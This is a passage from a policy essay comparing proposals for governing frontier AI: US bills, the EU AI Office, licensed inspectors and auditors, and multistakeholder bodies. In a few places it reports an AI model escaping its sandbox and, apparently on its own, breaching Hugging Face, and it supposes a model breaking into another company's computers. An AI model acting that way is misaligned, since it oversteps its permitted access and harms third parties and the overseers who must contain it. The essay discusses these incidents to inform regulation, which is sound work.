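Anthropic told Politico that the bill reflects proposals it had promoted since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks it reflects the company's business interests. He judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill at the time, and says it arguably makes a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. In June, Lutnick needed only a letter to do so. Anthropic can fairly reply that it had just lost two products to that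 letter, and that a judge is the most obvious protection against arbitrary decisions. But Congress could protect companies without so high a threshold, by letting a judge review whether officials had reasonable grounds for concern while still allowing officials to act before the danger was imminent.

### OpenAI's blueprint: a compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint, also from June 2026, separates testing from the release decision. CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release, and developers could not refuse. But CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

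The deadline would prevent an agency from blocking a product by delaying its review. The government would also learn what a model could do before its public release, so hospitals and banks might have time to repair the flaws it could exploit. A company that believes its models are safe could reasonably accept these terms.

It depends heavily on CAISI, however. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, points out that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. If CAISI fell behind, a compulsory evaluation would become a waiting period. The think tank also questions OpenAI's plan to create a market of private assessors. It suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier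 companies to examine.

If CAISI can't stop a dangerous release, the developer's main reason to hold back is that it might have to pay for the damage. OpenAI accepts liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. A developer that ignored a written warning from CAISI would then be in a weak position if somebody sued. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI offers only a single principle on liability. That principle doesn't specify who could sue, what they would need to prove or which precautions would count as reasonable. Without those details, no company can tell how much a reckless release would cost it.

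### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have moved towards stronger powers than either company proposed. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden some state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. LawAI, a think tank, advised Congress not to pass the bill as written, but said a similar one with stronger federal powers and more room for the states would be "an excellent first step".

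The FRONTIER Act followed in July. In September, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts.

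In the first week of December, Jacobs, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. By then Trahan had revised FRONTIER, and the new version did not carry Obernolte's name. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three share a basic structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations and the government could block dangerous models.

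| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| **Who decides on release** | The developer, if the model meets federal standards and the Commerce Secretary doesn't block it | The government, which must approve each model first | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary steps in |
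| **Stronger state laws** | Survive | Survive | Survive, after the revision |

MONITOR is a licensing bill, while the other two give the government a veto. The difference matters most when the agency is late or unsure. An overworked agency will hold up safe models under a licensing system, because developers can't release a model until officials approve it. If officials have only a veto, the model goes out unless they object in time, so they will miss dangerous ones when overworked. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

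**SAFE AI** would give the government the most control over what happens inside companies. Government staff would test models before developers used them internally and again before release, so they might have examined OpenAI's model before it broke out of its sandbox. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models grow in capability, or restrict the resources used to build them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A public agency could then order the kind of slowdown that Hassabis wants his Standards Body to coordinate.

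Developers would also be liable when their models do unintended things that harm third parties. If a model escaped a test environment and broke into another company's computers, that company could seek damages even though nobody had told the model to do it.

The main weakness of SAFE AI is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model but would lack most of the tests and standards it should use to decide when to do so. It was in roughly the same position last June.

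**FRONTIER** is the least prescriptive of the three, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version shows how a lawyer might repair the procedure that Lutnick used. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the size of the developer. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), only a company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation.

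If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend a model's development, internal use or release with a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new written finding. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would carry the burden of proof, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

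Under the July text, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could not avoid the hearing by using another law for that purpose. But a future Secretary might still avoid it by presenting a fear of foreign military use, like Lutnick's over Fable, as an ordinary export question and writing another letter.

Two other provisions deserve more attention. The bill treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite a danger the public would not accept. The bill also lets the regulator raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Developers keep getting more from the same computing power, and if a dangerous model one day needs fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the agency would have to go back to Congress before it could regulate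 that model.

The politics have shifted most on state law. California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in those areas, and the Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws. Companies understandably prefer one national rule to fifty, but a weak federal law that displaced the state ones could leave the public less protected than it is now. None of the three December texts would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls her bill "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah to remain free to write its own safeguards.

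None of these texts is close to becoming law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Schiff and Trahan, but President Trump can veto whatever they pass. SAFE AI is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

### The EU AI Office

Europe already has the kind of regulator that Congress is debating. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act (2024). Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026.

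The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These rules cover European companies and American companies that offer models in Europe.

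The Office is more like a consumer safety agency that can order a recall than like the FAA, because a developer doesn't need its permission to release a model. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

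A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, advises the Office. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Office a formal alert, which can trigger an investigation. The experts can't order a model's withdrawal, and the Commission decides how to respond to their warning. This is a sensible way to use specialists because it lets them directly warn the people with legal power, while leaving the judgement about acceptable risk to an institution that Europe's parliament and courts can hold to account.

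In practice the Office relies a good deal on cooperation. In 2025 independent experts drafted a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still obey the Act and prove its compliance in some other way, whereas a purely voluntary body would lose its hold on a company that declined its code.

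The Office has had its full powers for only four months, so it is better evidence that a legislature can write such a system than that the system works. Its hardest test will come when it wants a large American developer to withdraw a popular model. The Act also has a gap that matters after OpenAI's sandbox escape. A model that a company uses only for its own internal processes doesn't normally count as being on the market, so the developer's main duties may not apply until it prepares to sell the model.

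### The case against a new regulator

Opponents worry first about losing ground to China. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the Trump administration came to office intending to win the AI race and remove regulation that it thought was in the way. A licence that takes three months would delay American companies but not a Chinese laboratory that never sells in the United States. Regulation can cause real delays, but their extent depends on its design. The FRONTIER bill would reserve its heaviest duties for a handful of very rich companies, and a veto causes delay only if somebody uses it. The administration has also found it necessary to intervene, stopping one company's models and delaying another's within a single month. Developers can plan for published rules more easily than for one-off interventions by the White House.

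The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a deeper objection when he argued that officials can't gather all the scattered knowledge on which good economic decisions depend. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information they need, and that their rules can therefore be both burdensome and useless. Getting that information is hard in AI because the developer may be the only one who knows how it trained a model or what went wrong in testing.

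Supporters can partly answer the objection that a regulator would know less than the companies by putting the burden of proof on the companies. An FAA inspector doesn't need to know more about an airliner than Boeing does, only enough to tell whether Boeing has met the standard. Access also helps, which is why SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies. But neither helps an agency that can't recruit people who understand what they are evaluating, and CAISI has struggled to keep even a director.

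Even a well-informed regulator may write its rules at the wrong time. David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can still change a young technology but doesn't know what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, too many people depend on the technology for change to be easy. Anthropic made a version of this argument in 2023 and 2024. It feared that binding rules would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so in 2025 it supported laws that required developers to disclose their tests and report incidents.

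Amodei now says the dangers have arrived, citing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026. That is strong evidence about cyberattacks, but weaker evidence about the other risks he lists. He writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from models acting on their own may not be far behind. By the standard Anthropic applied in 2024, detailed rules on those two risks might still be premature.

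The better reply is that Congress can set the duty in law and leave the choice of tests to an agency. A statute can require developers to keep the risk of a biological attack low, while the agency decides each year how to measure that risk. FRONTIER's July text requires a review, at least once a year, of what a developer's safety framework must contain. An agency can rewrite a bad test, though seldom quickly. If a country waits for an epidemic before it creates a regulator, it will learn what the rules should be only after terrible harm that nobody can undo.

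The remaining objection is that the country already has enough law. People can sue a company whose negligence injures them, state attorneys general can pursue deceptive businesses, and hacking is a crime whether or not the hacker uses AI. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has good reason to prevent it, and it knows more about its own model than any official does. Courts also judge actual injuries, so they don't have to guess which hypothetical dangers will occur.

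The economist Steven Shavell worked out when this argument holds in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits work better when companies understand the risks better than officials do. They also cost less to administer, because courts are needed only when something goes wrong. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims would struggle to bring a case. Shavell concluded that society should often use both.

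Frontier AI fits both halves of his analysis. The developers do know more, which is a reason to make them liable, as SAFE AI would. But someone who used a model to plan a cyberattack might leave no trace of which one, or might have removed the safeguards from a copy that anyone could download. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns. The release of an engineered virus could cost more than every AI company is worth, and a developer has no further financial reason to prevent deaths beyond the number that would bankrupt it.

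## The case for private inspectors under public rules

A government that struggles to hire AI specialists could require developers to pay private firms to inspect their models, and supervise those firms itself. Officials would still decide how much risk the public should bear. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would both use private inspectors in this way. However, an inspection firm has a reason to please the developer that hires it.

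### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the best-known version of the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that both of the usual options fail because governments don't know enough to write detailed technical rules for AI, and private standards bodies have no democratic mandate to settle questions such as what counts as discrimination by an algorithm. Their solution is to let governments choose the goals and private inspectors find ways to reach them. It would work in four steps.

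1. **The government sets an outcome.** This could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle that experts interpret. China already has a numerical standard for chatbots, which must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones.
2. **It licenses several inspectors.** Companies and non-profits can both apply, but they must show that their methods achieve the outcome.
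3. **Developers must hire one of them.** A developer can choose its inspector and later switch to another. The inspector can impose requirements and, if the government authorises it, collect fines.
4. **The government inspects the inspectors.** It measures their results and tests their methods, and it can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of one that is too lax.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of public experts would license only companies whose tests justify "high confidence" that attackers can't use the model to make such a weapon. The panel would decide what counts as high confidence and raise the standard as testing improved.

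Unlike the FINRA model, Hadfield and Clark's plan would have the government set the goal and would not let a single private body control the methods.

### What inspectors would compete for

Inspectors would compete mainly on price and convenience, because the licence would fix the minimum level of safety. Hadfield and Clark still expect competition to improve inspection over time. An inspector that found a faster way to test for dangerous skills could charge less and win customers, so investors would have a reason to fund better tests. Engineers who know how models fail could leave AI companies and start inspection firms. Inspectors would also have a reason to report rivals that cheated.

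But a developer may prefer the least demanding inspector. If it can switch freely, an honest inspector could lose a customer by finding a serious problem. Inspectors are meant to fear losing their licence more than losing a customer, but that can work only if officials notice bad inspections.

Officials can judge an inspector of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but a careless inspector of biological risk might have a perfect record until the first disaster. To check its work, they would have to repeat some of its tests or try attacking models it had already passed. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would need its own technical staff for this, so their system would reduce CAISI's hiring problem without solving it.

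The frontier industry may also be too small for the market they describe. They warn that competition among inspectors would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular kind of AI. There are only about five frontier companies, so an inspector with two of them as customers could hardly afford to lose either. The government could cap each inspector's market share, but with so few customers, a cap might leave every inspector with too little work to pay for good tests.

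### How to pay an inspector

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) built a mathematical model to find out which payments would make inspectors vigilant. The model has 50 inspectors and 50 AI companies. The companies race to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that would wipe out its winnings.

Each inspector first decides how much effort to put in. In the main example, a careful inspector has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless one catches nobody. A company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies can see how careful their inspector is before they choose whether to be safe, unsafe, or safe only when the inspector is careful. Over time, inspectors and companies copy their most successful peers.

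Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay inspectors. The government offers 1.2 units for each company inspected, and careful inspection costs one unit more than careless inspection.

A **bounty** pays an inspector only when it catches an unsafe company. Once companies learn to behave safely under a careful inspector, that inspector catches nobody and loses one unit, while a careless inspector loses nothing. Inspectors therefore stop investing in careful inspection, and companies go back to cutting corners. In the long run, the companies in the model behaved as if nobody were inspecting them.

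The government gives every inspector a **vigilant payment** but takes it back if it discovers that the inspector missed an unsafe company. A careful inspector with well-behaved customers keeps the 1.2 units and finishes 0.2 ahead, while a careless inspector whose customers cut corners loses the payment and finishes with nothing. More generally, if careful inspection costs *c* more than careless inspection, and a careless inspector still catches an unsafe company with probability *q*, the payment must be larger than *c*/(1 − *q*²).

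Vigilant payments made many inspectors careful. When every company behaved safely, some inspectors grew complacent and unsafe companies returned for a while. The payments also failed where companies gained so much from speed that they would cut corners under any inspector. In those cases, even a careful inspector missed too many unsafe companies to earn back its costs.

The model also compares this market with a government that inspects companies directly and catches them just as often. The government did better where society wanted companies to slow down, because it never became complacent. But it also slowed companies down where the risk was low and society gained from speed, so the market did better overall.

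That result is a weak reason to choose a market for frontier AI. Bova and colleagues find that needless delay matters much less when a disaster would badly harm people outside the industry, which is the kind of disaster most supporters of frontier regulation worry about. The model also leaves out collusion, although its designers expect companies to pay more to inspectors who are likely to judge them favourably. The lesson about bounties is more useful. If good inspection deters bad conduct, a government that pays inspectors only for the bad conduct they discover will pay the least to those who do the job best.

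### A standards board with auditors

Any licensing system needs an agency to issue licences, and Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that a federal agency could do this independently. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he notes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June. A president could dismiss an AI regulator for refusing to punish or spare a company.

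Gadinis wants an independent board to write safety standards for frontier developers, and outside auditors to check that each developer follows them. He thinks the companies have already built much of what the auditors would inspect. Microsoft's internal reviewers of sensitive uses of AI, for example, have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to allow real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But outsiders have to take the companies' word that such procedures work, and Gadinis points out that OpenAI's non-profit board failed as a check on its chief executive.

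Gadinis takes accounting as his model. In 1973 professional accounting bodies founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in London, which he describes as a club for its first quarter-century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to their firms and drew their salaries from a separate foundation, so the companies that had to follow the standards no longer employed the people who wrote them.

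In 2009 the foundation added a monitoring board of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission. These authorities approve the foundation's trustees, who then choose the standards board's members. Gadinis describes this more loosely as a veto over who sits on the standards board, and says the authorities gained no other power. Politicians can therefore influence appointments but can't write the rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards. The United States has its own standards, written by a similar private board.

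This is a good precedent for keeping a standards writer at a distance from both industry and the president, but the international board took 28 years to become independent. The board also depended on governments more than Gadinis's argument suggests. The SEC's refusal forced the reform, and companies follow the standards because national laws require them to. Governments can also pressure the board after adopting its rules. In October 2008, the European Union pushed it to hurriedly let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses on them, and the board skipped its usual public consultation.

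Auditors also need inspectors of their own. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts while earning more from Enron for consulting than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to register and inspect auditors, and by making companies' independent directors, rather than their executives, responsible for hiring them. A standards board for AI would need similar safeguards, or developers could choose a lenient auditor.

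Hadfield and Clark would have a more basic objection. They paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization had published by the summer of 2022, and the licence barred them from sharing the documents. They find that a later standard, ISO/IEC 42001, calls for companies to adopt objectives such as fairness but lets them decide what those objectives mean. An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed every step of such a standard and still learn little about whether its model was dangerous. Gadinis's board could write stricter standards, but its members would be unelected.

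### The White House commitment

Six companies have promised to hire auditors without waiting for a standards board. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. As Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to four things:

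- controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- enough authority for oversight staff to prevent models from hacking or entering systems without permission;
- assessments by outside parties;
- an independent committee of each company's board to review progress reports on the controls.

The agreement followed a breach at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI faces a class action over the incident, and the plaintiffs argue that the company is liable even though its AI acted autonomously. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff worries about the security of its models months earlier. An outside auditor might have raised those worries with the board, if the auditor reported to it and not to the executives who had ignored them.

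The commitment had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable agreed with its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. No deadline applies to the audit itself, so a company could keep the commitment by hiring an auditor on time, even if the auditor never finished the audit.

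Each company chooses its own auditor. The board committee reviews compliance, and none of the deadlines requires a company to publish the audit or send it to the government. The auditor would also check controls against standards that the company wrote, and those aren't due until a month after the auditor is hired.

Breaching the agreement carries no specific consequence. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI, but misuse is a different problem from a breach of the agreement. He did not list the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive consumers and might pursue one that advertised an audit it never commissioned.

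The commitment still has some value because outsiders can check on 1 January whether the companies have kept it, and a company that misses the deadline will have to explain itself to customers, investors and a government it can't easily ignore. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start". The commitment would be stronger if the companies had agreed to let somebody else see the results.

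### California's registered auditors

California has gone further. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that, according to his office, set the nation's first standards for independent AI audits and assessments (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Some headlines overstate the laws, neither of which makes every frontier developer hire an auditor. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework in his bill, SB 813, voluntary.

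SB 813 creates a class of approved inspectors called independent verification organisations. They must have relevant expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set up the system for selecting and regulating them. The agency must also consult working groups on standards. Each approved organisation will report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting at least 12 months after its approval.

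The second law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. The same agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes these as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The registry will set standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. California had only passed the law requiring registration when Gadinis wrote, a week after the signing, that the state had "registered the inspectors".

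An early version of SB 813 was much closer to a regulatory market. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates. In injury lawsuits, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators removed all these provisions.

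Removing the protection from lawsuits makes the law safer but weaker. The protection would have given developers a strong reason to hire an inspector, but also to choose a lenient one. Without it, a developer that expects to do badly has little reason to volunteer for inspection. California's existing law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but not to hire anyone to verify that they follow them.

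The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because California was setting up its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. Hadfield and Clark partly answer this worry by suggesting that an inspector could hold licences from several governments, so a developer could satisfy all of them through one inspection even if their goals differed slightly. OpenAI supported the two laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

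### Licensed and unlicensed inspection

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, governments would license inspectors and require developers to use them. California will license inspectors but won't require most developers to use them. The White House has persuaded developers to use inspectors, but nobody licenses those inspectors.

| | Regulatory market | California's laws | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
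| **Must developers be inspected?** | Yes | No, under SB 813 | They have promised to be |
| **Who sets the goal?** | The government | State law, with standards still to come | Each company |
| **Who chooses the inspector?** | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer; auditors for covered audits must register from 2029 | The developer |
| **Who checks the inspector?** | The licensing agency | The Government Operations Agency | No public body |
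| **Who learns the results?** | The inspector, and the government when it checks the inspector's work | The agency and legislature receive annual reports from verification organisations | The company's board committee |
| **What can happen to a lax inspector?** | It can lose its licence | The state can regulate it | The company can replace it |

Unlicensed inspection can begin sooner. Six companies should have auditors two years before California's registry opens, and a future licensing agency could learn from their mistakes. Developers may also show more to an auditor they trust than to one the government has approved. But a licence gives an honest inspector some protection from the developer that hires it. If every licensed inspector must report the same kind of danger, the developer gains less by firing the one that found it.

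A licensed inspector still depends on the developer's money. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a way to end that dependence in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring and paying their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the state's regulator chose the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

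The same method would suit frontier AI, since CAISI could assign inspectors to five or so companies without much paperwork. Developers would lose the freedom to choose their inspectors, and inspectors would have less reason to compete. Hadfield and Clark count on that competition, though it might never have been strong with so few customers. Engineers in Gujarat could check an inspector's work by measuring the smoke from a chimney a second time. To do the same for AI, CAISI would need tests good enough to show that an inspector had missed something.

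## The case for a multistakeholder body

Under the designs described so far, companies, officials or inspectors would make the decisions. Everyone else could influence them only by voting, suing or taking their business elsewhere. The French hospital that lost Fable in June had no vote in the United States and no hearing where it could object. A multistakeholder body would give organisations like that hospital a part in such decisions.

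Supporters argue first that people affected by AI know things that engineers and officials don't. Anthropic's engineers can measure how many attacks Fable's new classifier blocks and how many harmless coding requests it refuses, but they can't calculate how many refusals a blocked attack is worth. A bank that fears hackers will accept more refusals than a small software company that loses working hours to them. An official could guess at both answers, but it would be better to ask the bank and the company.

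People may also accept a rule more readily if they helped to write it. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), a study of Chicago residents, the psychologist Tom Tyler found that obedience depended more on whether people thought the authorities treated them fairly than on whether they expected punishment. Companies may give more weight to expected punishment than individuals do, so the study is better evidence about the public than about developers. A multistakeholder body can also include a Kenyan researcher and an American company without waiting for their governments to sign a treaty.

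### How the internet is governed

Internet governance offers the best evidence that multistakeholder bodies can do serious work. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards that let separately owned networks exchange data. Anyone can take part by joining its mailing lists. Because it has no formal membership to determine who could vote, its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead.

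Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains how working groups reach rough consensus. The chair asks whether anyone can't live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it. The group must answer each technical objection by changing the proposal or explaining why the problem isn't worth fixing. If the objector is still unhappy after a proper answer, the chair can declare rough consensus anyway, and the objector can appeal. At meetings, the chair may ask people to hum for the option they prefer, which gives a rough idea of the group's opinion without a count that somebody might mistake for a vote.

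If a hundred people support a protocol and five warn that it will clog the network, there is no consensus until someone answers their objection. Resnick also imagines a participant who loses an argument and recruits a hundred supporters, mostly from the same company. The chair can disregard these supporters if they have nothing to add when asked for their reasons. A company therefore can't win just by sending more people, provided the chair can recognise a good objection and is willing to rule against a large company. Resnick wrote partly because he thought standards were slipping, with some chairs treating hums as votes and some participants agreeing to ignore the flaws in each other's proposals.

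ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates domain names, has a more formal structure. Companies that sell domain names, other businesses, non-commercial users and the managers of national domains such as .fr each have their own groups, often called constituencies. These groups draft policy and choose every voting board member except the chief executive, either directly or through a nominating committee.

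Governments have only an advisory committee at ICANN. Since 2016 the board has needed a 60% vote to reject advice on which the committee has reached full consensus, and it must then look for a compromise. The committee had considerable influence even before that, and governments used it to delay Amazon's bid for the .amazon domain for years, though they couldn't stop it. Amazon applied in 2012, Brazil and Peru objected, the committee advised against the application, and the board refused it in 2014. Amazon then won an independent review, and in 2019 the board decided to let it have the name.

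The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* explains that a contract with ICANN once gave the United States arguably more influence over the domain name system than any other country had. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, held the contract and also authorised changes to the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .com.

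In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up this role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place. ICANN's participants spent two years writing a plan, and NTIA approved it in June 2016. The contract expired on 30 September, and an ICANN affiliate now does the work, according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016). The plan also gave the participants what ICANN (2016) calls "direct recourse" against decisions of the organisation or its board. Together, they can now reject ICANN's budget and remove its directors.

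ICANN, a multistakeholder body, took over a job from the US government, and the internet kept working. But by then ICANN had spent 18 years under American supervision, and it had inherited a system that nearly everyone already used.

### Komaitis's network of institutes

In September 2026 the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries called for compulsory testing of frontier models before deployment. They also proposed exploring a new international institution to set standards and help verify that developers follow them. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the testing but doubts that one institution should be at the centre. He thinks governments first need more people who can examine a model without relying on its developer.

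Komaitis takes his model from internet security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disrupted much of the early internet, and the response was disorganised. The United States then set up a coordination centre, but it never became a world authority on cybersecurity. Companies, universities and governments formed their own response teams, and in 1990 some of them created the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to share information. Each team could deal with problems on its own network and warn the others.

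He wants AI safety institutes to develop in the same way. They would test models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims, using methods similar enough for an institute in Nairobi to compare its results with London's. The Nairobi institute might notice a problem with a model's use of a local language that testers in Silicon Valley had missed. Institutes would need accreditation to show that they could handle a frontier model securely. Developers would then give them controlled access.

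Governments would still make the rules, companies would supply access and technical information, and civil society would describe how AI affects people's lives and rights. Komaitis wants to prevent any one participant from controlling the knowledge that the others need, but he doesn't want every participant to have an equal seat.

This would have helped in June, because several institutes could have checked Amazon's jailbreak at once, but someone would still have had to decide what to do about it. If the London institute judged a model safe and the Nairobi institute judged it dangerous, the network would have no way to settle whether the developer could release it. The institutes would also depend on developers for access unless governments required it. Komaitis's plan therefore works better as a source of evidence for regulators than as an alternative to them.

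### Why companies follow internet standards

Komaitis himself warns against copying the IETF or ICANN, because AI is far more concentrated than the internet. The incentives to comply also differ between the two fields. A network operator that ignores a basic IETF standard can't exchange data with other networks, so it will adopt the standard without being inspected. An AI developer that skips a month of safety tests reaches the market a month earlier, while much of the extra danger falls on other people.

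The internet has had trouble with rules of this second kind. In 2000 the IETF published advice on blocking data with forged return addresses, which attackers use to flood websites without revealing the source of the traffic. A network has to do the work of installing the filter, which mostly protects victims on other networks. Two decades later, researchers were still finding many networks that had not installed it.

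ICANN has more control over companies that sell domain names than a voluntary AI body would have over developers. Companies need ICANN's accreditation to sell the most common domain names, but developers don't need anyone's accreditation to put a model online. Governments could create a similar requirement, for example by forbidding cloud companies to run models that hadn't passed the body's tests, but the body's participants could not do so alone.

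The comparison holds up better for some of the less contentious work. Developers and testers would all save time if they used one format for incident reports. A warning about a new jailbreak also helps every developer that receives it, much as FIRST's members benefit from one another's warnings. The members of a multistakeholder body could probably agree on these things without much compulsion. They would have more difficulty with a rule that kept a profitable model off the market.

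### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU has already tried writing rules for frontier AI in this way. Its AI Act leaves much of the detail of developers' duties to a code of practice. In September 2024 the AI Office began a drafting process with around 1,000 participants, including national representatives and observers, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who led four working groups and wrote the text.

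The experts published their first draft on 14 November 2024 and received 354 written responses. A second draft followed on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. They finished the code on 10 July, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

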